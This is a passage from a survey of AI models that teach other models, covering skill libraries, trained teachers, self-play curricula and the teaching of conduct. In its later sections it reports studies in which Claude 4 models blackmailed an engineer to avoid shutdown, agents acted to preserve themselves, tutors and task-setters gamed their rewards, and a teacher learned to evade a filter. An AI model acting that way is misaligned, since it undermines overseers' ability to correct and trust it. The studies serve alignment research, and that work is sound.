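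Harootonian and colleagues ran 12 models on 20 graphs and their mirror images, and checked which rule best predicted each model's choices. The optimal rule was the best predictor for most models, and most scored close to the best possible result. Human teachers had split into a high-scoring group and a lower-scoring group that seemed to use simpler rules.

The researchers also prompted the models to think about the learner. Before choosing a link to reveal, each model had to name three links that the learner probably didn't know. The same exercise had improved people's teaching, even after they stopped doing it. The models named sensible links, but their later teaching didn't reliably improve and sometimes got worse. Most of them had little room to improve, so this is weak evidence against such prompts in general. It does show that a model can reasonably describe what its student lacks and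 still not choose a better lesson.

A good fit to the optimal rule doesn't prove that a model infers what the learner knows. The model may have learned a shortcut that turns routes and rewards into good choices. The task is also unusually easy to reason about, because the teacher is told that the learner always takes the best route it knows. A real agent might leave an inventory unfinished because it misread the task, missed an item or ran out of actions, and each of these problems needs a different lesson.

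### Student-aware teaching

Liu and Wu designed a method, Student-Aware Teaching, in which the teacher investigates why the student fails before writing the lesson. The teacher maintains a learner model of the student and its harness. This model contains a profile of what the student does, including its successes and failures on each kind of task, and a list of hypotheses about why it fails, each with supporting evidence and a level of confidence. One hypothesis might be that repeated stock queries use up the student's actions before it can finish restocking.

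The teacher tests its hypotheses with diagnostic probes. A probe varies one property of a task, such as the number of items in the inventory, and the student attempts each version without any skills. If the student succeeds with 12 items and fails with 16, its limit probably lies between the two. The probe is inconclusive if the student passes every version or fails every version, or if the results follow no clear order.

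In each round, the teacher proposes up to three skills. A skill $s$ enters the library only if it has a positive estimated utility on a set $P_s$ of one to four development tasks:

$$\widehat{U}(s)=\frac{1}{|P_s|}\sum_{x\in P_s}\bigl[Y(x,\{s\})-Y(x,\emptyset)\bigr]$$

$Y$ is 1 if the student passes task $x$ and 0 if it fails. The student attempts the task first with the skill and then with no skills.

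In the main experiment, Claude-Sonnet-5 taught DeepSeek-V4-Flash for four rounds, and the student then attempted 60 new tasks twice each. For comparison, Claude-Sonnet-5 also served as a generic teacher, which worked from the student's failed attempts and used the same admission test but had no learner model or probes. The table gives the percentage of attempts that passed.

| Run | No skill | Generic teaching | Student-aware teaching |
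|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 79.17 | 75.83 | 85.83 |
| S2 | 77.50 | 85.00 | 87.50 |
| S3 | 70.83 | 86.67 | 87.50 |
| S4 | 72.50 | 76.67 | 85.00 |
| Mean | 75.00 | 81.04 | 86.46 |

The student-aware teacher's advantage over no teaching is fairly certain, with a standard 95% interval from the four runs of about 5 to 18 points. Its advantage over generic teaching is less certain, with an interval of about −2 to 12 points. In S3, that advantage was one more successful attempt out of 120. The student-aware teacher also cost more, at $0.39 per run compared with $0.23, so it had more computation as well as more information.

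Student-aware teaching beat generic teaching by the most on shell tasks (71.9% versus 62.5%) and inventory tasks (86.5% versus 76.0%), where a student can understand the job but still miss a file or run out of actions. In S2 to S4, the untaught student never renamed every file when some were in nested folders. It succeeded a third of the time with generic teaching and every time with student-aware teaching. On arithmetic problems, where the student mainly needs the right formula, generic teaching did slightly better.

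### How one lesson changed

The clearest case comes from a separate experiment in which Qwen3-14B taught the smaller Qwen3-8B. Two of the student's first inventory attempts reached the ten-action limit. The student-aware teacher responded with a probe, in which the student passed with two items and failed with five or more. The teacher then wrote a skill that began with one query for all the stock levels. The student passed three of four development tasks with this skill and none without it, so the skill's estimated utility was $(3-0)/4 = 0.75$.

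The generic teacher wrote a plan that also sounds reasonable, in which the student lists the items, checks each one's stock, restocks those below the threshold and keeps track of what it has done. On one test task, the student following this plan listed the items three times and made seven single-item stock queries, which used all ten of its actions before it had restocked anything. Using the student-aware skills, the student finished the same task with two bulk queries and one restock call.

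Without any skills, the student scored 8.33% on all the inventory tests. The generic plan lowered its score to 0%, while the student-aware skills raised it to 91.67%.

This lesson probably accounts for all of the student's improvement. Across all the tests, Qwen3-8B rose from 38.3% without skills to 53.3% with student-aware teaching, a gain of 15 points. If a fifth of the test tasks were inventory jobs, as in the main experiment, the inventory gain alone would add 16.7 points, so the student must have done slightly worse on the other tasks overall.

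### Testing whether the learner model matters

Liu and Wu ran several controls to test whether knowledge of the student caused the gains. In one, they gave the teacher a fixed, false profile of DeepSeek-V4-Flash while it watched the real student work. One version described the student as a frontier model for which step limits hardly mattered, and the other as a tiny model that needed detailed help with everything. The teachers proposed 48 skills over four runs, and none passed the admission test. Generic teachers, which had no profile, had 13 learned skills left in their libraries at the end of the four main runs, so a badly wrong profile was worse than none. The false-profile teachers also used about as much computation as those with an accurate learner model, which suggests that extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. But both false profiles were extreme, and a real teacher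 is more likely to be slightly wrong about its student.

They also tested the method on S2 with parts removed. The student scored 87.5% with the full method and 83.3% when either the probes or the list of hypotheses was removed. Each version was run separately and compared with its own untaught student. The gain was 10.0 points with the full method, 5.0 without hypotheses and 1.7 without probes. These are single runs, so the differences could be due to chance.

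The teacher without probes was still good at predicting which tasks the student would fail. Its Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result, where lower is better) was 0.036, compared with 0.041 for the full method and 0.180 without hypotheses. Knowing that a student will fail a large inventory evidently isn't enough to write a good lesson about it.

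In another control, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3.8-Flash each used the library that Claude-Sonnet-5 had written for the other. A program matched skills to tasks by category, so neither student's results depended on how well it chose skills.

| Student | No skill | Its own library | The other student's library | Own minus other (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 10.0 (2.5 to 18.3) |
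| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 87.5 | 93.3 | 90.0 | 3.3 (0.0 to 7.5) |

Each student did better with its own library than with the other's, which supports the idea that the lessons fit a particular student. If one library had simply been better, both students should have done better with it. Both also did somewhat better with the other's library than with none, so probably much of what they learned was useful to either student.

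### After the teacher leaves

Whether a lesson helps also depends on how the student receives it. Liu and Wu tested the saved libraries without the teacher in three ways: the student chose its own skills, a program matched them by category, or the student received all of them. Qwen3-8B gained nothing when left to choose, because it never chose a skill in 120 attempts, but it gained 15 points when it received the same skills automatically. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 8.3 points when it chose for itself and lost 14.2 when it received the whole library. The matching program relied on category labels, which real tasks may not have.

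Some students gained little from a teacher that studied them. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 88.9% untaught and 90.6% with either the generic or the student-aware teacher, even though the student-aware teacher predicted the model's results better in two of three runs. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 92.5% with generic teaching and 91.7% with student-aware teaching. Qwen2.5-3B's score also barely changed across two runs.

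In an eight-round experiment with harder tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 78.0% without skills, 80.7% with generic teaching and 84.3% with student-aware teaching. The interval for the difference between the two teachers was 0.0 to 7.7 points, and the student-aware teacher's advantage came entirely from shell tasks. One of that teacher's probes was also unreliable. It indicated that the student could restock eight items but not twelve, but a later probe in the same run showed that the student could handle sixteen.

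The admission test is also weak. Of the 12 student-aware skills that could be examined in full, eight had entered the library after a test on a single task. A worthless skill can pass such a test by luck. If the student has a 50% chance of passing the task with or without the skill, it will pass with the skill and fail without it a quarter of the time. The actual rate of lucky admissions must have been lower, because none of the 48 skills from the false-profile teachers got in. But one task is still very little evidence that a skill works on others, and the test doesn't cover how skills work together.

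The final tests used only familiar kinds of task, so they don't show whether a teacher could use what it knows about a student to prepare it for an unfamiliar one. Liu and Wu also tried the method in four existing coding harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. The gains were between 1.0 and 5.2 points, and none was clearly distinguishable from zero.

### Training a teacher on its student's results

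Claude-Sonnet-5 was an ordinary model following instructions to teach. Developers can also train a model to teach by rewarding it according to how its student responds. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, did this with a 7B teacher that received both a problem and its correct solution. It only had to write an explanation connecting the two, so it could teach problems that it couldn't solve. Its reward was

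$$r = r^{\text{SS}}-\lambda\,r^{\text{KL}}$$

$$r^{\text{SS}}=\operatorname{avg}\{\log\pi_s(s\mid t,q)\}+\alpha\min\{\log\pi_s(s\mid t,q)\}$$

$$r^{\text{KL}}=\operatorname{avg}\{D\}+\alpha\max\{D\},\qquad D=D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_\theta(t\mid s,q)\,\|\,\pi_s(t\mid q)\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $s$ is the solution and $t$ is the explanation. The teacher's token probabilities are $\pi_\theta$ and the student's are $\pi_s$. The averages, minimum and maximum are taken over tokens. Cetin and colleagues set $\lambda=3$ and $\alpha=0.01$.

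The term $r^{\text{SS}}$ is high when the explanation leads the student to assign a high probability to the correct solution. On its own, it would reward a teacher for simply repeating the solution. The term $r^{\text{KL}}$ discourages this by measuring how much the teacher's probabilities for the explanation, given the solution, differ from those of a student that has seen only the question.

Suppose an explanation that states the answer outright has $r^{\text{SS}}=-0.1$ and $r^{\text{KL}}=0.9$. Its reward, ignoring the small $\alpha$ terms, is $-0.1-3(0.9)=-2.8$. A step-by-step explanation with $r^{\text{SS}}=-0.3$ and $r^{\text{KL}}=0.2$ gets a higher reward, $-0.3-3(0.2)=-0.9$, even though it makes the solution less likely.

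Cetin and colleagues then fine-tuned students on the explanations. They compared these students with others that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's explanations of the same problems, after another model had tidied up those explanations. The scores are averages over two mathematics tests and one science test.

| Student | Training examples | Untaught | R1's explanations | 7B teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
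| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17,000 | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1,000 | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The small teacher's students did better in every case, but some of the margins depend on very few questions. Most of the lead for the 32B student trained on 1,000 examples came from four more correct answers on the 30-question AIME. The 7B teacher also did not fully replace R1, because it had trained briefly on R1's explanations before its reinforcement learning began.

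An experiment on the teacher before that reinforcement learning gives better evidence for the reward. The teacher wrote 16 explanations of each problem, and the researchers ranked them by reward and trained a separate student on each rank. The students' scores followed the ranking closely, with a correlation above 0.89. The top-ranked explanations produced 90% of the gain from R1's explanations, so selecting explanations may provide much of the benefit without further training of the teacher.

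The reward also used a fixed 7B student, yet the explanations helped a 32B student too. This suggests that the teacher learned to write explanations that students in general can follow, rather than to diagnose what a particular student lacks. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) adapts the teacher more closely to the student by training it, before on-policy distillation begins, to continue the student's partial reasoning to a correct answer. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), the teacher adjusts its hints while the student trains. On simulated household tasks, the student kept reheating objects it had already put in place, so the teacher clarified its hint. The teacher gave another hint less often because the student had begun to succeed without it.

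In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to find out what kind of help each student needed. The students were copies of one small model with preferences for different kinds of help, such as a plan or a diagnosis of their latest attempt. A filter blocked any advice that didn't suit the student and gave the teacher the reason. The teacher's reward was the student's improvement on the problem. Students scored 36% alone, 48.6% after lessons from the untrained teacher and 69.0% after lessons from the trained one. With a teacher trained only on students without preferences, they scored just 52.0%.

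Part of that difference comes from the teacher learning to get past the filter. But the teacher trained on varied students also did better with students that had no preferences (76.2% versus 63.1%), so the variety seems to have improved its teaching in general. The students' preferences were also unusually easy to infer, because the students stated what was wrong with the advice they rejected.

Xu and colleagues tested students on the same problem that the teacher had just discussed, with the accepted parts of the conversation still available. Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, used a stricter test to train tutors intended for people. After the lesson, a simulated student attempted a variant of the problem and could see only what it had written itself, with the tutor's words hidden. The reward was based on the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

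$$\Delta=\frac{p_{\text{after}}-p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

A student that goes from 25% to 40% has a gain of $\Delta = 0.15/0.75 = 0.2$. If the student gets worse, $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The tutor received a penalty instead if it made a factual error or gave away the solution.

Without those penalties, the tutor handed over the solution in 61% of conversations, while its students improved just as much. Giving away the answer no longer raised or lowered the reward, so the tutor kept doing it. With the full reward, the tutor more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their answers. It also largely stopped using techniques that gradually withdraw support, such as setting independent work, because the reward covered only one problem at a time.

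## Deciding what the student should learn next

When a student learns by practice and a verifier marks each attempt pass or fail, the student needs tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. An automatic curriculum supplies these tasks by choosing from an existing collection as the student improves, or by having a model write new ones.

### Why some tasks teach nothing

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, has the student attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. If attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, its advantage is

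$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When two of eight attempts pass, each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each fail −0.58. When all eight fail or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) shows that most existing methods have this weakness. On-policy distillation avoids it because the teacher scores every token, even in a failed attempt.

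If the student passes a task with probability $p$, the chance that $G$ attempts include both a pass and a fail is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | Mixed result in 8 attempts | Mixed result in 32 attempts | Average attempts until both a pass and a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | nearly 100% | 3 |
| 20% | 83.2% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 96.6% | 10 |
| 2% | 14.9% | 47.6% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 1,000 |

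Success rates of 80%, 90%, 98% and 99.9% give the same figures as 20%, 10%, 2% and 0.1%. The last column uses the formula $1/(p(1-p))-1$ from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

*DAPO* (2025) discards any problem that the student solves on every attempt or on none, and draws others until the batch is full. *DSPO* (2025) uses the same filter to train search agents. The student still spends time on the discarded problems, and the filter discards more of them as the student improves, because it solves more problems on every attempt. *Where Groups Split* (2026) instead predicts which problems the student will solve on only some attempts, and offers it those. This worked better than choosing problems uniformly at random for 1.7B and 4B students on mathematics and logic.

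*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) points out that a task can be important even when every attempt at it gets the same result. A student with a 2% success rate fails all eight attempts 85% of the time, but the task may be what it needs to learn. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems a model failed completely and its relative performance. This doesn't prove that the failed problems held training back, because weaker models fail more problems anyway.

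### Success rate, learning progress and regret

The simplest selection rule uses the student's current success rate, $p$. It maximizes $p(1-p)$, the variance of a pass-or-fail result, which is highest when $p$ is 50%.

*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (Matiisen et al., 2017) chooses the student's next task by learning progress, the slope of the student's score on each task over time. The teacher picks a task more often while the score is changing and less often once it levels off. It uses the absolute value of the slope, so a task also comes back when the student starts to forget it.

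Regret is the difference between the best possible score and the student's own. The best possible score on a new task is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second student. In their method, PAIRED, a third model designs the tasks and tries to maximize

$$\text{regret}\approx U(\text{antagonist})-U(\text{protagonist})$$

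where $U$ is a student's score, the protagonist is the student being taught and the antagonist is the second student. A designer rewarded only for the protagonist's failures could set impossible tasks. With PAIRED, an impossible task earns nothing because both students fail it. Students trained this way did better in unfamiliar environments than students trained on random environments or with a designer rewarded only for their failures.

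Here is an invented example in which the three rules disagree about the next inventory task.

| Task | Student's success rate, before and now | Second student | $p(1-p)$ | Progress (points) | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restock 2 items | 95%, 97% | 98% | 0.03 | 2 | 1 |
| Restock 8 items | 20%, 35% | 70% | 0.23 | 15 | 35 |
| Restock 16 items | 0%, 0% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Use a tool that breaks at random half the time | 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

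Only learning progress picks the sensible task, restocking eight items. The success-rate rule picks the broken tool, because any task with a random result can appear to have the ideal difficulty. Regret picks restocking 16 items, which the student always fails, so GRPO would have no successes to compare with failures. Estimated regret can also be too low. If the second student is weak too, the estimate is zero even for a task that both students could eventually learn.

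Learning progress works here only because the table has no noise. If each success rate came from 20 attempts, the measured change for the broken tool would have a standard deviation of about 16 points, as large as the real progress on eight items. *Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes two other problems. The rule can keep returning to a task the student has nearly mastered, because the score on that task still changes slightly while the next task shows no progress. And when the student fails everything at the start, all tasks look equally good, so the teacher wastes time on tasks the student can't yet learn.

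### Models that set their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, dispensed with the collection of tasks. One model both proposes Python tasks and solves them, starting from a single example program that returns its own input. A task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the others. (When the missing part is the program, it gets several pairs of inputs and outputs.)

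Running the program produces the correct output even if the model couldn't have predicted it. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs, so it rarely accepts tasks with random results.

The model's reward for proposing a task depends on $\bar{s}$, its average success when it tries to solve the task:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar{s}=0 \text{ or } \bar{s}=1\\ 1-\bar{s} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

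Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as favoring moderate difficulty. However, with eight attempts, a task solved once earns 0.875 and a task solved four times earns 0.5. A very hard task usually earns nothing, because the model fails all eight attempts. If the model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, the expected reward is $(1-p)-(1-p)^8$, which is highest when $p$ is about 26%.

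The table compares this training with the best result Zhao and colleagues list for reinforcement learning on human-curated tasks from the same starting model. Each score is an average across coding and mathematics tests.

| Starting model | Before training | Self-set tasks | Curated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

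Zhao and colleagues emphasize that their best 7B model beat every model trained on curated tasks by at least 1.8 points, but that compares their coder-based model with one that started from plain Qwen2.5-7B. When both models started from the same base, training on self-set tasks gave better results than training on curated tasks in one case and slightly worse results in two. That is still impressive for a method that needs no human-written tasks.

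Most of the gain came from training the model to solve tasks. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the plain Qwen model to propose tasks but trained it only to solve them, it still reached 45.4. Larger models improved more, with the 3B, 7B and 14B coder models gaining 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. On tests resembling the training tasks, the 3B model levelled off while the larger ones kept improving. The Llama model occasionally wrote alarming reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that such systems still need oversight.

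*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removed the program that checks answers. One copy of a model writes questions near the limit of what a second copy can solve, and the second copy learns to give whichever answer it already gives most often. The paper reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.5 points on mathematics tests and 7.5 on general reasoning. But if the second copy gives the same wrong answer in five of eight attempts, training makes that mistake more likely. Wrong answers are most likely to be the most common ones on questions near its limit.

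### Rewarding the teacher for the student's progress

A student may learn nothing useful from a moderately difficult problem, so Sundaram, Quan and colleagues measured the student's progress directly in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (2026). They collected competition mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts, and made two copies of the model, a teacher and a student.

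In their method, SOAR, the teacher writes several sets of 64 questions and answers. Copies of the student train on each set for 10 updates and then attempt 64 of the hard problems. The reward for a set $X$ is

$$R(X)=\text{Acc}(\text{student trained on }X)-\text{Acc}(\text{student before})$$

averaged over several copies because such short training is noisy. The student then returns to its earlier weights. If the teacher's average reward exceeds one percentage point, the student trained on the best set becomes the new starting point, and the teacher has to help a better student. The teacher never sees the hard problems.

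Sundaram and colleagues then trained fresh students on the questions that had led to these promotions, along with half of the hard problems, and tested them on the other half. Here are the results on one problem set, MATH.

| Training | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 9.6% |
| Hard problems only, with four times as many attempts | 12.4% |
| Hard problems and the teacher's questions | 18.9% |

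The gain on a second set, HARP, was 4.2 points. Questions written for MATH also added about 6 points on a third set that SOAR hadn't used. The comparison with ordinary training may not be equal, because SOAR trains several students at each of up to 200 steps, which may take more computation than giving ordinary training four times as many attempts.

The student could solve a few of these problems before training. In the summary by Sundaram and colleagues, it solved about 8% of the MATH problems at least once in 32 new attempts. Even after training on the teacher's questions, it solved only about 2% on a single attempt, compared with 0.5% after training on the hard problems alone.

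Real problems of ordinary difficulty worked better than the teacher's questions, which gave 75% of the improvement that the 6,750 standard MATH training problems did. Even 128 real problems chosen at random did about as well as all 6,750. A developer who already has suitable easier problems therefore has little reason to have a teacher generate them.

The researchers also trained three teachers with a reward for asking moderately difficult questions. Such a teacher's 128 questions contained the equivalent of about 11 distinct ideas, compared with 35 for the untrained model and 32 to 35 for teachers rewarded for student progress. Students of one of the three difficulty-rewarded teachers made little or no progress, though the other two teachers were very effective.

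Only 33% of the promotion questions had a fully correct solution, according to the model that Sundaram and colleagues used as a judge. One question asked for the value of $x$ in $f(x)=(x^2+1)/(x-1)$ and gave the answer 2, although there is no equation to solve. The questions rewarded for difficulty had correct solutions 55% of the time, but the student learned less from them. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that a question's structure matters more than its answer for a stuck student. However, the two groups of questions also differed greatly in variety, so the comparison doesn't show how much the wrong answers harmed learning.

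Progress was limited. No run had more than four promotions, and the teachers' rewards levelled off within 200 steps. Training did not make the teacher better at solving the hard problems itself. The untrained model sometimes wrote equally good questions, so training mainly made the teacher write them more reliably.

*MagicBeanStalk* (2026) starts from 1,250 hard problems that the model gpt-oss-120b failed in all eight attempts, and has teachers break them into smaller ones. It counts a breakdown as useful if seeing the smaller problems and their solutions helps at least one student solve the original. New problems must then pass a separate test of whether they are the right difficulty for the model in training. This method produced usable problems from substantially more of the 1,250 than the comparison methods did.

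### Tasks for agents

A task for an agent needs a way to check the result. In *Skill Self-Play* (2026), the model that proposes a task also writes the checks, such as unit tests, and the solver doesn't see them. The proposer's reward is $1-2|\nu-0.5|$, where $\nu$ is the solver's success rate, so a 50% success rate earns 1 and a 2% rate earns 0.04. The system withholds the reward if the checks are badly constructed, because a faulty check could make a worthless task look moderately difficult. A growing library of written skills gives the proposer reusable task patterns and validation programs.

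*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) has a model turn optimization problems into stories. The model must then recover the mathematical problem from the story and write code to solve it, and external programs check both. The solver attempts each new problem eight times, and only problems it solves on some attempts but not all stay in the curriculum.

Estimating a long software task's difficulty from eight attempts can take a lot of compute. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) instead trains a generator of software-engineering tasks with a reward read from a model's internal activity, which takes less compute. According to the paper, a generator trained on any such substitute can learn to exploit the substitute's errors or produce the same few tasks repeatedly.

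### When no verifier exists

Without a verifier, the teacher can't measure a success rate, so it can't tell whether a task is too easy or too hard. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) warns that generated tasks may then swing between trivial and impossible. They may also drift towards tidy, familiar problems and leave out rarer ones, such as interpreting a subtle metaphor. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) explains that this repetition can be hard to notice because questions with different wording can still ask the same thing.

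*SCOPE* (2026) uses a fixed copy of the original model as a judge. The judge reads a source document, writes a scoring guide for each task and marks the solver's answers. It also screens the tasks, because without screening the task-setter started writing generic tasks unrelated to the document, which earned it more reward. The judge allows training on open-ended tasks, but its scores are only as good as its understanding of the document, and it doesn't improve as the solver does.

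The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a study that found self-play usually collapses unless the system controls what enters the training data and ties its rewards to something real. For code, running the program does both, but for essays or advice, developers have to build a substitute for each.

### When a shuffled order does as well

Training a language model on easy problems before hard ones often makes little difference. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested this order on artificial deduction problems, with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found no consistent advantage over a random order with the same amount of training. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training from easy to hard helped more on hard problems and the reverse order helped more on easy ones, but mixing all the problems evenly gave the best overall results.

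Other experiments did find a benefit. In *Ladders of Thought* (2026), easy-to-hard order beat random order, hard-to-easy did worst, and a curriculum that adapted to the student did best. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) found that training in random order usually reached the same peak scores as training with a curriculum but was less stable. At one point, a model trained in random order produced no working designs in 15 tries. For programming problems, *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found only modest gains from adding easier versions of hard problems, and the gains depended on the schedule.

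Order probably matters less when the collection includes many tasks that the student sometimes passes, since a random batch will then usually contain something to learn from. If the student fails every task, reordering them can't help, and somebody has to add easier ones. The easier tasks don't always have to come first. Sundaram and colleagues put them first for MATH, but for the other two problem sets they mixed easy and hard problems throughout training.

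## Teaching conduct as well as skill

A program can check whether an inventory is fully restocked, but not whether a model was right to refuse a request. Developers therefore teach conduct by writing down principles and having models apply them. The teacher model may rewrite the student's bad answers, write examples of good ones, explain the reasons for a rule, or grade what the student does. It is often hard to tell whether the student has adopted the principle or just learned what its grader rewards.

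### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it would also help with harmful requests. They wanted to train it to decline such requests and explain why, without having people label harmful answers. The human guidance on harm consisted of 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and a few worked examples of the procedure.

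In the first stage, the model criticizes and revises its own answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then prompt the model to criticize its answer, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi is an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. When they prompt it to revise the answer, it advises against hacking. The model repeated this process four times for each of 182,831 requests, with a principle drawn at random each time. Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the requests and revised answers, without the critiques, and added ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

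The second stage replaces human judgments of harm with AI feedback. The fine-tuned model writes two answers, A and B, to each request. A separate feedback model reads them along with one of the principles and gives a probability that each is the better answer. If it gives A 60% and B 20%, the label is 75% for A. A preference model then learns to give each answer a score $r$ that reproduces these labels, usually through the formula

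$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A 75% label corresponds to a score difference of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The preference model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the student to write answers that score highly.

Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels of harm. It also almost never avoided a question. But with too much training it became overly harsh, or told most people who sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", because the preference model scored such phrases highly.

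### Teaching the reasons

In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas in the tests the model acted as an agent with tools. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of model-written examples and measured how often it took the unethical option in three such tests.

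| Training examples | Tokens | Unethical option taken |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the examples in the second row helped only a little, even though the model behaves well in all of them. For the third row, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed them before training. The responses then included more of the model's reasons for behaving well.

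In the last row it's the user who faces the dilemma, so the examples look very different from the tests. Claude drafted each request and an answer, then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. A student trained on the answers before this rewrite took the unethical option 19% of the time. The researchers used Sonnet 4 to write these examples instead of the more capable Opus 4, because Opus 4 was more prone to the behaviour they wanted to remove.

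The advice examples also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment. Training on near-copies of the tests didn't carry over as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training examples.

The same good behaviour can follow from different principles. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained two copies of a model on documents that gave different explanations for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical chats in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions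 on politics.

They then used this method to reduce unethical actions by agents, with documents explaining why a model shouldn't act to preserve itself. Together with ordinary demonstrations, the documents reduced the rate of such actions from 68% to 5% in one 32B model and from 54% to 7% in another. Demonstrations with written reasoning but no documents reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With far more demonstrations, however, the second model did about as well without the documents.

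Li, Wichers and colleagues also compared teaching models rules alone with teaching them rules and the reasons for them. Models that had learned only the rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify a harmful action. In one model, adding the reasons reduced such reinterpretation from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing well and another on documents about AI systems choosing badly, then gave both reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The first model did better on questions close to the documents, but the two scored about the same on most chat tests. Neither differed clearly on agent tests from a model trained without such documents.

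The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. OpenAI used fictional scenarios instead of explanations of the model's own principles, and did no safety training afterwards. Li, Wichers and colleagues also found that documents were much less effective without demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at preventing harm, so their result doesn't show that the benefit would survive long training in mathematics and code.

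A developer can also store what a model learns about conduct separately from the rest of the model. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, trained small low-rank corrections on texts about a constitution. These made models better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), although the training included no harmful requests. The developer can strengthen or weaken the correction while the model is in use, but strengthening it also makes the model less willing to help with harmless requests.

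### AI researchers as teachers

In these studies, people decided how to train the student. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave that job to AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8, and studied ten failures in small open models. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. An earlier agent, Zhang, Sleight and Benton's *A3* (2026), had already reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks.

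| Failure | What the student does wrong | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Fulfils a harmful request hidden in a trick prompt | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully for a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
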